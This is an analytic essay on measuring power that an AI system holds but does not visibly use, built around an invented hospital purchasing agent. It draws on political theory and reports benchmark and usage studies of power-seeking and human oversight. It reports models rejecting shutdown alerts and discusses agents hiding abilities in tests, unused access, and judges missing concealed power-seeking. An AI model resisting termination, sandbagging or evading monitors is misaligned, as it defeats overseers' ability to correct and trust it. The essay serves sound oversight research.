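# Measuring power that an AI system holds but does not visibly use

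## What unseen power is and what has to be specified before measuring it

In its broadest sense in political science, power is the ability to bring about outcomes or to block them. People and institutions often hold power they do not visibly use, and political scientists have disagreed for some seventy years about how to detect it. The same difficulty arises with AI systems that take part in decisions. Such a system can shape what happens through what people expect of it, the choices it presents to them, or abilities it has never used. An observer who records only the system's actions may miss all three.

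In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI purchasing agent to draft its orders for supplies such as gloves, drugs and infusion pumps. The agent drafts 1,000 orders a year, and a manager looks at each draft and either approves it or sends it back. She sends back 20 a year and approves the other 980, or 98 percent, which go out as drafted.

Nobody can tell from that record who controls the hospital's purchasing. The manager may have firm views that the agent has learned from her past approvals, in which case the agent has little power of its own. She may have stopped reading the drafts months ago. Or she may read every draft carefully, but each names only one of the nine suppliers who sell the product, and she never learns of the other eight. The log would look the same in all three cases. This is called observational equivalence, meaning that different distributions of power produce the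 same record. Distinguishing the cases would require a different kind of evidence, not another year of the same log, and which kind depends on the form of power in question.

### Forms of power in the purchasing office

Exercised power is the easiest form to see because it involves an action by its holder and a response to that action. Suppose a hospital manager intends to reorder the pumps that the wards already use, but an AI agent drafts an order for another make, with a note on maintenance costs, and she signs it. The log shows when the agent drafted the order and when she signed it, but an assessor also needs to know what she would have bought without the note.

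Latent power is an unexercised ability to bring about or block outcomes. Suppose a technician left the agent with login details for the suppliers' ordering site, which would let it place or cancel orders without going through the manager. It has never done so, and the log of drafts and approvals contains no trace of the login.

An anticipated reaction is a change in one party's behavior caused by what it expects another party to do. The manager may approve a draft she dislikes because she expects a second draft to take two days, and the ward would run short before then. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions. The agent may also anticipate the manager's reactions. If it drafts only what it predicts she will sign, the 98 percent reflects her power over the agent.

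Agenda control is influence over which options or questions reach the people who decide. The agent has it if it chooses which one of nine suppliers they see. In the extreme case, called a non-decision, an issue such as whether to switch to washable gowns never comes up.

Concealed power is latent power that its holder deliberately hides. If the agent deliberately forecast prices far worse than it could when the hospital tested it, its forecasting ability is concealed. The unused login is not concealed if the agent has done nothing to hide it; nobody has looked for it. This distinction affects the choice of method, because a competent audit of accounts will find the login, but an ordinary test of ability may miss an ability the agent is hiding.

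These forms overlap and can turn into one another. A latent ability may start producing anticipated reactions once people learn of it. A holder who hides an ability well gives up any deference it might have brought, because people do not adjust to a power they do not suspect. In a new preface to his book on power, published by Circus Bazaar, the sociologist Steven Lukes describes a further form, in which people come to want what the powerful want them to want, even without open conflict.

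### Power without action, or luck

In several of these cases the holder does nothing, and theorists disagree about whether such a party is exercising or even showing power. In *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes (2021) argues that someone who gets an outcome without having to act, because of how others regard him, has more power than someone who must work for it. His example is the self-censorship of journalists under authoritarian regimes. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out without being told. Lesser mafiosi, who have to plead and bribe, envy him. Abizadeh contrasts this view with those of the political theorist Brian Barry, who distinguishes people who do well by exercising power from passive beneficiaries of what others do, and Keith Dowding, who calls the advantage of such beneficiaries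 "systematic luck".

One merit of Barry's account is that it could be computed. Lukes and Haglund (2005) report in *Power and Luck* that he defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Power grows with the range of opposing preferences against which you remain decisive. Suppose the purchasing agent favors a certain glove maker, and the manager would choose that maker in 95 cases out of 100 without a draft from the agent and in 98 with one. The agent's luck is then 0.95 and its decisiveness 0.03. Neither number shows what would happen if the manager came to prefer another maker. If she would still sign the agent's draft 90 times out of 100, the agent has power that the ordinary record could not have shown. If she would sign only 10 times, about as often as she would then have bought those gloves anyway,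 the agent had been lucky.

Lukes and Haglund object that luck poorly explains a match between interests and outcomes that persists for years, since something must keep reproducing the match, and that something may be power. The objection has some force in the hospital case. The agent's drafts may match the manager's preferences because the agent has learned from her or because she has learned from the agent, and the match is reassuring only in the first case.

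The two camps also ask different counterfactual questions. To test whether someone holds power, Abizadeh varies the holder's wishes and asks whether the outcome would come about if the holder favored it. Barry varies everybody else's preferences. An assessor of an AI system can try both tests. The first is unusually easy with software, because the hospital can change the agent's instructions in a test and see whether the orders follow, whereas nobody can reset a person's wishes that way.

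### Control by the agent and control over it

In writing on AI safety, "control" usually means people's control over AI systems. Here it means an AI system's control over outcomes. Whether more of one means less of the other depends on the definition of power. Under some definitions, a hospital can have firm control over its agent while the agent has a lot of control over purchasing.

In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) compared five formal definitions and found that they disagree on whether the total amount of power is fixed. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik give each voter in a committee a share of power according to how often that voter would cast the deciding vote. These shares always sum to one, so whatever one party loses another gains. Other definitions measure how far one party can change another's behavior or rewards, which allows everybody's power to be zero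 at once. Riker imagines three people with equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence each other. Each has a third of the power under the Shapley-Shubik definition, but none under the other kind.

Showing that the manager can overrule the agent whenever she likes doesn't show that the agent controls little, because she may still buy what it suggests even if she can switch it off. A hospital can also lose control of purchasing for reasons unrelated to the software. For example, a regional contract may have fixed the suppliers before anyone drafted anything.

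Lukes would object to attributing power to an AI system. In the Circus Bazaar preface he holds that we attribute social power to individual or collective agents, not to machines or algorithms, and he ties this to our practice of holding the powerful responsible. He seems right about responsibility: if the hospital buys the wrong drug, the hospital and perhaps the vendor must answer for it. His objection has less force against measurement. Whether orders would change if the system's instructions changed is a factual question, which an assessor can investigate without deciding whether the software has judgment or interests of its own. Still, a careless assessor could credit the software with too much power, since a vendor that can rewrite the system's instructions overnight may hold much of that power.

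### The parts of a power claim

The statement "the agent has power over purchasing" leaves out too much to be useful. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl made the same point about "the President has power over Congress" and listed four parts that a useful statement would add. The base is everything the holder can exploit, such as the President's patronage, veto, standing with the electorate and charm. The means are what the holder does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the set of responses the holder can get, such as the passing or killing of a bill. The amount is a probability, such as a 9 in 10 chance that the Senate will let the President's veto stand if he promises a judgeship to five key senators.

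The base of the purchasing agent's power includes its price data, its place at the start of every order and its unused login. Its means are drafting, ranking and adding notes. The scope may include the brand of gloves but not the surgical budget. In Dahl's formula, the amount of power is the probability that the manager buys a product when the draft names it, minus the probability that she buys it when the draft does not.

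An example from Dahl shows why that comparison matters. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right, which they do. People would think him mad if he claimed power over the traffic, because the drivers would have kept right without him. A policeman who diverts the cars down a side street does have power over them, because they would not have turned without him. Most of the 980 approvals could be like Dahl's command, since the log doesn't show whether the outcome would have been the same without the system.

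When claims about power leave parts unspecified, two people can seem to contradict each other while agreeing on the facts. The vendor may say the agent has no power, meaning that its means do not include placing an order, while a nurse may say it has a great deal, meaning that its scope includes the gloves she has to wear.

Even when every part is specified, some comparisons are not possible. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought that deciding whether he or the police had more power required an arbitrary choice, because no valid method combines scope, number of people and change in probability into a single scale. The same problem arises in deciding whether the purchasing agent is more powerful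 than last year if it has since taken on the pharmacy's orders and lost its say over the choice of supplier.

The four parts of Dahl's scheme are a good way to state a claim about latent power, but his formula by itself measures exercised power. He requires the holder's action to come before the response. In an anticipated reaction the response comes first, so his definition covers it only if some earlier act taught people what to expect. He also describes the base as "inert" until someone exploits it, so the unused login is listed as part of the base but not measured.

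### Mistaking the signs of power for power

Anyone measuring a capacity has to infer it from what the holder has done and what resources the holder has. Lukes accepts both as evidence, but it is a mistake to treat either as the capacity itself. Morriss (2011), in entries for the *Encyclopedia of Power*, discusses two forms of this mistake, the "exercise fallacy", which equates power with its exercise, and the "vehicle fallacy", which equates power with the things that confer it, such as money or weapons.

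Behavioral measures, which are computed from what the AI system does and how people respond, make the exercise fallacy easy to commit. The approval rate, for example, would stay at 98 percent if the agent lost its login to the suppliers' site or gained ten more, as long as it wasn't using any of them. A low reading on a behavioral measure is good evidence that the agent did little, but people then report that it can do little.

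A resource measure counts what the AI system could draw on, such as permissions, money, computing power or running copies. It risks the vehicle fallacy, which is mistaking resources for power itself. An agent with forty permissions may be unable to complete a single order if every supplier phones the manager to confirm. Lukes points to Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where military superiority was not the same as power.

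Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally. The power of money, for instance, depends on how much other people have. This correction seems fair. In the hospital, the agent's stock data give it a lot of power if nobody else can see stock levels, and almost none if the manager has the same figures. A count of the agent's permissions is still a poor measure of its power, but it improves when compared with what everyone else in the building can do.

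Morriss, who treats power as a form of ability in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (2002), also distinguishes "ableness" from "ability". Lukes explains ableness as what an agent can do at a given place and time under the conditions that hold there. Ability is what the agent can do across a range of standard conditions. An agent that could use the suppliers' site but has no login has the ability without the ableness. A technician can create a login in a few minutes, so an assessment that measures only ableness may soon be out of date for the hospital.

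### Possession or relation

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argues that power exists only between people and depends on what the person subject to it values. In this view, power "cannot be possessed", although we have so far described it as something an agent has.

Bachrach and Baratz describe three cases in which a sentry with the same gun orders an approaching man to halt. The first man stops, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. The gun made no difference, so the sentry exercised no power. The second man rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him. Bachrach and Baratz call this force rather than power, because the man never complied. The third man wants to die, so he ignores the order and the sentry shoots him. Here, they argue, the man held the power, since he used the sentry's duty to get what he wanted. They suspect that the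 United States mistook the instruments of power for power itself when it armed Chiang Kai-shek during the Chinese civil war.

The full definition requires that the parties' values conflict, that the weaker party actually comply, and that it do so for fear of losing something it values more than what it gives up. On this definition, an ability that nobody has yet used or yielded to is not power, and the purchasing agent, which threatens no one, would have hardly any. Anyone who wants to measure latent power has to reject this exclusion of unused abilities. Lukes does, because he defines power as a capacity, which can exist without being used.

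Power can be a capacity and still depend on other people, so the two views disagree less than they appear to. Bachrach and Baratz are then right that an agent's power can change while the agent stays the same, and this matters in practice. If the manager who dreads delays retires and her successor does not mind them, the agent immediately becomes less able to get an unwelcome draft approved. A developer who tests the model in isolation will not detect the change. Latent power is therefore best stated as a capacity with respect to named people in a named setting.

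### What the assessor has to settle first

Before choosing a measure, an assessor has to specify whose power is being measured, over what, against whose resistance, at what cost and over what period.

"The purchasing agent" could mean the underlying model, the hospital's installation of it, all the copies running in other hospitals, or the vendor behind them. Dahl describes a company president whose officials adopt every new policy he announces. Someone then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him beforehand. The manager may be like that president, announcing decisions that originate with the agent. But the agent may be in the same position if its drafts follow a ranking that a wholesaler supplies.

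To specify what the power is over, Bachrach and Baratz would have the assessor record the range of matters it covers, how deeply it affects people's values, and how many people it affects. Only some of this can be counted. Lukes observes that a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can't, even if the second judge has a wider choice of lesser sentences, and that such rankings always rest on value judgments. A say over blood thinners is more power than a say over gloves, and the assessor should state that ranking openly instead of hiding it in a weighted score.

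A measurement of the agent's power to overcome resistance has to specify whose resistance. The agent may prevail easily over a manager with forty drafts to clear before noon and fail against a finance director who has decided to stop it. Lukes distinguishes power in the present circumstances, which is greatest where obstacles are smallest, from power across circumstances, which is greater the larger the obstacles it can overcome. A record from a year in which nobody objected is mostly evidence of power in the present circumstances.

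Measuring an agent's power involves both what the agent would lose by using it and how much effort others would need to refuse. If the agent could hold up the hospital's orders and the staff would disconnect it the same afternoon, it has real power but would lose a lot by using it. A manager who needs forty minutes of paperwork to reject a draft is in a weaker position than one who needs a single click, even though both have the same formal authority.

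The period matters because permissions and dependence change over time. After two years with the agent, the hospital may have let its human buyers go. If so, the manager can no longer choose to do the work by hand, as was possible in the first month, even though nobody decided to give up that option.

Once these are settled, "the agent has power" becomes a claim someone could check. For example, the claim might be that the hospital's installation of the agent can get its preferred gloves ordered in nine out of ten cases when this manager would rather have another brand, without anyone curtailing its role. The claim would apply to an ordinary quarter under the agent's present permissions.

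## Counting what the AI system does and how often people overrule it

An assessor can often check a claim like the one about gloves against logs the hospital already keeps. Behavioral measures built from such logs either compare what people do when the AI system acts with what they do when it doesn't, or count a particular kind of act. Both types miss some forms of power, and the comparison can also show influence where there is none.

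### Dahl's measure and the Senate

Dahl's formula for the amount of power is the simplest behavioral measure that includes a comparison. He calls the amount M, for the German *Macht*, and writes p₁ for the probability of a response when the holder acts and p₂ for its probability when the holder does not:

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the boy goes swimming instead. If a manager distrusted the purchasing agent so much that she avoided whatever it named, its M would be negative, even though it would clearly be affecting what she bought.

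The difficulty is usually p₂, because someone has to observe what happens when the holder does nothing. Dahl faced this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. A senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the Senate passes the bill in those three cases. The senator's power as a supporter is p₁ − p₃ and his power as an opponent is p₃ − p₂. Dahl adds them:

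M* = (p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂

The term for doing nothing cancels, so nobody has to observe it. But nobody had recorded what the senators did before each vote, so the researchers used each senator's vote as a sign of his earlier position and efforts. Their final ranking compared senators in pairs. Senator George, for example, would rank above Senator Knowland if the Senate passed a larger share of the bills that George favored and Knowland opposed than of the bills that Knowland favored and George opposed.

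Using votes in place of earlier efforts creates what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. The chameleon is a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes the same way. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails. His p₁ is 1, his p₂ is 0 and his M* is 1, the highest possible score, although he has influenced nobody. The paired comparison also puts him at the top. A satellite, Dahl's term for a senator who merely copies a powerful colleague, scores as high as that colleague.

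An AI system that learns from people's past choices can easily become a chameleon. Suppose the purchasing agent drafts each glove order for whichever brand, A or B, it predicts the manager wants. She approves 98 percent of the drafts and buys the other brand when she rejects one. She therefore buys A 98 percent of the time when the draft names A and 2 percent of the time when it names B. M* is 0.96, even if the agent has only been predicting her preferences.

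Dahl concluded that only observations from before the vote could separate the chameleon from a senator with real influence. The hospital can make such observations with little effort by having the manager write down, for one month, which brand she intends to buy before she opens each draft. If her notes match the drafts 98 percent of the time, the drafts are changing very little. If they match 60 percent of the time and she still signs 98 percent of the drafts, the drafts are changing at least 38 orders in every 100. The exercise may understate the agent's ordinary influence, because people tend to hold more firmly to a choice they have written down.

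### When people comply anyway

M can also miss real influence. Suppose that in its first month the agent attached warnings about late deliveries to every draft naming a certain supplier. The manager now avoids that supplier in 97 out of 100 orders with a warning and 97 out of 100 without one. M is 0.97 − 0.97, or zero, even though the agent caused the supplier to lose the hospital's business.

Dahl equates the absence of power with statistical independence, meaning that the response is equally likely with and without the act. The polite request to Jones and the redundant warnings therefore both score zero. This is another case of observational equivalence, and a longer log would only make that estimate more precise. An assessor who computed M every month would see it fall from a high value to zero and might wrongly report that the agent's influence had faded, when the manager had learned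 what the agent would tell her.

### Counting power-seeking acts

Researchers often test whether a model tends to gather power that nobody gave it by counting only the model's acts, not how people respond. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) did this in *SysAdmin*, making seven AI models administrators of a Linux system in an isolated test environment. They define power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. Their five categories are self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, unauthorized changes to the environment, and strategic concealment.

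In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Azarm and colleagues varied whether the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests that checked its work, and whether they included a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each model completed ten runs under each of the four combinations, for a total of 400 tasks per model and 2,800 overall.

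A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the transcripts, including the reasoning that the models wrote beside their commands. It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 percent. There were 14 flags with neither instruction (2.00 percent), 7 with the threat alone (1.00 percent), 15 with the notice alone (2.14 percent) and 15 with both (2.14 percent). These are too few to show that either instruction made a difference.

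Human annotators then upheld 40 of the 51 flags and rejected 11. Azarm and colleagues used these verdicts to correct the rates for the judge's errors. The correction uses the judge's specificity, which is the share of harmless tasks it correctly passed, and its sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it caught:

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

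With the judge's specificity put at 0.996 and its sensitivity at 1, the correction lowers the raw rate across all models from 1.82 percent to 1.43 percent, or 40 tasks in 2,800. A sensitivity of 1 means the judge missed no cases, so the correction can remove false alarms but cannot add missed cases.

| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate | Average score for resisting a change of goal (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
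| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0 |

The right-hand column concerns a security alert that told a model to abandon its task and included a code the model had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. Azarm and colleagues scored the refusals separately and left them out of the power-seeking rate, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

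An assessor who needs to know whether people can stop the system should care more about the refusal rate of over 60 percent than about the power-seeking rate of 1.03 percent. There is some case for leaving the refusals out, because the models generally replied that the alert might be fake, and a careful human administrator could have thought the same.

### What the low rates support

Grok 4 Fast's zero is the best result in the table, but its true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials that record no adverse events. For 400 independent tasks,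 the limit is 0.75 percent. An agent with that rate would average seven or eight such acts per 1,000 tasks, so a test that records none is compatible with several incidents a year in a workplace the size of the hospital's purchasing office.

Some assessors will want more than 95 percent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for zero counts that lets them choose the confidence level. At 99 percent, the same 400 clean tasks give a limit of about 1.15 percent.

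These limits are too favorable to Grok 4 Fast, because its 400 tasks came from 40 conversations, and events early in a conversation can affect the rest of it. If a whole conversation tends to go well or badly, the sample is closer to 40 than to 400, and the limit is about 7.5 percent of conversations. Every run also used the same ten tasks in the same order, so the result applies to those tasks under those instructions and is weak evidence about other administrative work or about buying gloves.

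*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers who see a zero count to ask how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Grok 4 Fast's exposure was short because it gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns. It completed between 31 and 43 percent of its tasks, compared with 75 to 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all the models, Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast may have stopped before power-seeking usually began. This is uncertain, since the link between task length and power-seeking held within only some of the models, but evaluators should not assume that a more persistent successor would also have a zero count.

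Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest rate, 5.56 percent, which amounts to about 22 tasks and more than half of all the upheld cases. Azarm and colleagues attribute many of these cases to hallucination. The model could see the names of later tasks, made up instructions for them and started work. The other six models together have a rate of about 0.75 percent. The average for all seven is 1.43 percent, but it would be lower if confusion did not count as power-seeking.

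The judge may also have missed cases. Annotators reviewed every flag, but only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed as harmless. They checked 51, then an unstated number of others, and agreed with the judge each time. A sensitivity of exactly 1 depends on their assumption that the judge was also right about the rest. By the rule of three, 51 clean checks alone would allow an error rate of up to 5.9 percent, or about 160 missed cases, which is four times as many as the annotators confirmed. The additional checks lower this limit by an unknown amount, and the true number may well be close to zero.

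Azarm and colleagues ran a positive control to test whether the judge could recognize power-seeking at all. They openly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its role and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human reviewers agreed. This shows that the judge detects power-seeking when a model is told to pursue it and has no reason to disguise it, but not that it would detect a model that concealed its purpose or behaved well because it recognized the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so the control doesn't establish that the judge assesses other models' transcripts equally well.

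The 100 percent figure also counts whole runs, whereas the main results count tasks. The average overall power-seeking score in the control was only 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. One clearly flagged task in each run of ten would produce roughly that average. If that is what happened, the control is weaker evidence of the judge's sensitivity on individual tasks than the 100 percent figure suggests.

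With these reservations, the benchmark indicates that the seven models seldom did anything in these ten tasks that a fairly lenient judge recognized as power-seeking. It does not measure how much they could have done with their administrator permissions.

### Approval and interruption rates

Once an AI system is in use, an assessor can count how often people stop it or reject its proposals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such figures for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time of the study, the agent asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it do this in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with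 5 percent for less experienced users.

The approval settings alone would suggest that experienced users were giving up control, but the interruptions alone would suggest the opposite. Anthropic suggests that, with experience, users switch from approving individual steps to watching the work as a whole. That seems plausible, although the company acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

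People sometimes interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than overruling it. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. An assessor who wants an override rate would have to separate the corrections from the rest.

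A falling rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that its supervisors have become less attentive. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favors improvement, though Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

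Similarly, even a correct count of human involvement would show only that a person was present, not whether that person could change what happened. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic found signs of a person in the loop for 73 percent. The figure was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. The company treats such estimates as upper bounds, because its classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

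An override rate also doesn't show what share of the system's mistakes people catch. The hospital manager sends back 20 drafts a year. If 20 drafts were bad, she may have caught all of them, and if 200 were bad, she caught at most a tenth. The log would show 20 rejections in both cases. To find out which is true, an assessor can plant drafts with known errors and count how many she rejects.

Programmers did badly in a similar test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, close to the manager's 98 percent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the accompanying experiment in a post of the same title. Each of 1,053 paid developers received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6 percent refused it. According to Hyrax, a website that summarized the results, the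 refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support making an automatic alternative to human review the default on most Claude Code plans from August 14, 2026. Paid testers may also have had less to lose than people working on their own systems. Even so, most of the developers had the authority and opportunity to refuse a dangerous action and approved it anyway. The formal right to overrule an AI system is therefore weak evidence that people will use that right.

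The override rate also depends on what people are asked to approve. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its permission requests. The purchasing manager might likewise sign nearly every glove order but argue over the annual list of suppliers. A single rate would hide that difference, so the assessor should report the two separately.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure directly how decisions are divided between users and Claude. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

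These shares are more informative than an approval rate because they separate the matters people decide from those they leave to the agent. But a choice of file name counts as much as a choice of security method unless someone adds weights. The classifier could also attribute only decisions that left a trace in the session, so it missed cases where Claude never mentioned an alternative and the user never thought of it.

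### Influence in ordinary conversations

Many people use AI systems for advice, which leaves no action to approve and no log of what they do afterward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Using AI skillfully or heavily, or deferring to it, does not by itself meet this definition.

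A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from none to severe for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a validation set, and the screening step kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations.

The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. An example is an AI assistant confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software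 development. An average over all conversations would therefore be a poor guide to a service that gives personal advice.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for evidence that distortion had taken place, not just that it could. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). The evidence for actions was often that users expressed regret. They had sent messages that Claude drafted, for instance to partners or relatives, and came back to say that the words were not their own or that they should have trusted their intuition.

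Regret of this kind partly makes up for the missing term in Dahl's formula. Nobody observed what these users would have done without Claude, but they report that they would have acted differently. The method can therefore detect influence from a single transcript, with no comparison group, but only if the person recognizes the influence and returns to the same conversation to mention it, so Sharma and colleagues treat their figures as a probable lower bound.

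The search found no cases in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted. Applied mechanically, the rule of three would give an upper limit of two per million conversations, but only for visible signs of distortion, since a person whose values had shifted might never notice or say so. Sharma and colleagues do report ratings for this category in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, so the same method evidently found some cases there.

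Complaints are a particularly poor guide when the influence has succeeded. Most users who adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. In the rated sample, these conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with distorted actions received a much lower share. A company that relied on user ratings to detect unwanted influence would have noticed the regretted messages but missed most of the false beliefs.

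## Testing whether people are adjusting to what they expect

Override counts and user ratings record what people did after an AI system acted. In an anticipated reaction, people adjust beforehand to what they expect another party to do, so that party may never have to act. Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, argued that most influence works this way and leaves no outward sign of a change.

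Friedrich's example is a conversation with Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could name only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the office to change course. Friedrich replied that Crowe had forgotten the officials' almost daily discussions of how Parliament and the public would react to a proposed move. The officials usually guessed right, so they seldom had to reverse a decision. Friedrich also blamed anticipation for Britain's hesitation before the First World War. Lord Grey, the foreign secretary, believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it would fight beside France and Russia, so he put off making Britain's position clear.

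Under the first wording of Friedrich's rule, a group's influence probably pervades the whole setting if an observer can trace even one reversed decision to that group. Such a reversal is a reasonable hint about where to look, but it is weak evidence. The reversal over Venezuela shows that the public could force a change on that issue, but not that officials considered the public at other times. The absence of reversals shows even less, since officials who anticipated the public's reaction perfectly would never have to reverse a decision.

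*An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence* (March 1955) cites Friedrich alongside Herbert Simon's 1953 article on observing and measuring political power. Friedrich's rule creates a serious difficulty for such measurement because Dahl's formula needs an act by the power holder, and there may be none. If people correctly expect a reaction and adjust to avoid it, the reaction never happens, so an observer who counts reactions will record the fewest where people most firmly expect them.

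The adjustment can also go the other way. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. Congress passes them all, but this hardly shows that he has power over Congress. A Congress that was afraid of him and passed whatever he sent would produce the same record. The manager's approvals of the purchasing agent's drafts can be interpreted in the same two ways.

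A right of veto can likewise have a large effect without anyone using it. Suppose a program now receives $2 million a year, the legislature wants to give it $10 million, and the president thinks $4 million would be ideal. He will accept anything up to $6 million, which is as far from his ideal as the present $2 million. A legislature that knows this will pass a bill for slightly under $6 million, and he will sign it. His unused veto will have kept the program's funding about $4 million below what the legislature wanted. He would use the veto only if the legislature misjudged him and passed a bill for, say, $7 million. In this example, the number of vetoes reflects how often the legislature misjudges the president, and is a poor measure of how much the veto matters.

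### A manager who stops objecting

A simple model shows how deference can hide itself. Suppose the manager would like to change every draft, and her gain from doing so is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. She overrules the agent whenever the gain is larger than the cost she expects. That cost might be a two-day delay or a week of confusion while staff place orders by hand. The agent need not intend any of it. If she expects a cost of c, between 0 and 10, then

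share of drafts overruled = 1 − c/10

If her expectations are correct, 100 drafts produce these results:

| Expected cost of overruling | Drafts overruled | Total cost of the disruptions that follow | Total gain she gives up by approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 210 | 45 |
| 6 | 40 | 240 | 180 |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 320 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

When she expects no loss, she always overrules the agent. When she expects a disruption with a loss of 6, she overrules the agent 40 percent of the time. When the expected loss is 10, she never overrules the agent, and the disruption never happens.

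The third column shows that the trouble an AI system causes can be a misleading measure of its hold over people. The total cost of disruptions rises at first, peaks at 250 when the expected cost is 5, and then falls back to zero as she gives up objecting. An incident log would show no disruptions whether she could overrule the agent at no cost or never dared to.

The last row also matches the record of a system whose drafts are always right, because in both cases she overrules nothing and nothing goes wrong. The two cases differ only in the gain she gives up, which a log of drafts and approvals does not include.

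In practice, some drafts will be good and others won't. If q is the share that she would gain from changing, and those gains are again spread evenly from 0 to 10, her override rate is

r = q(1 − c/10)

The hospital's rate of 2 percent fits a manager who objects to 2 percent of the drafts and expects no cost, one who objects to 20 percent and expects a cost of 9, and one who objects to every draft and expects a cost of 9.8. The log contains only the rate, which isn't enough to solve the equation for both the share of drafts the manager objects to and the cost the manager expects.

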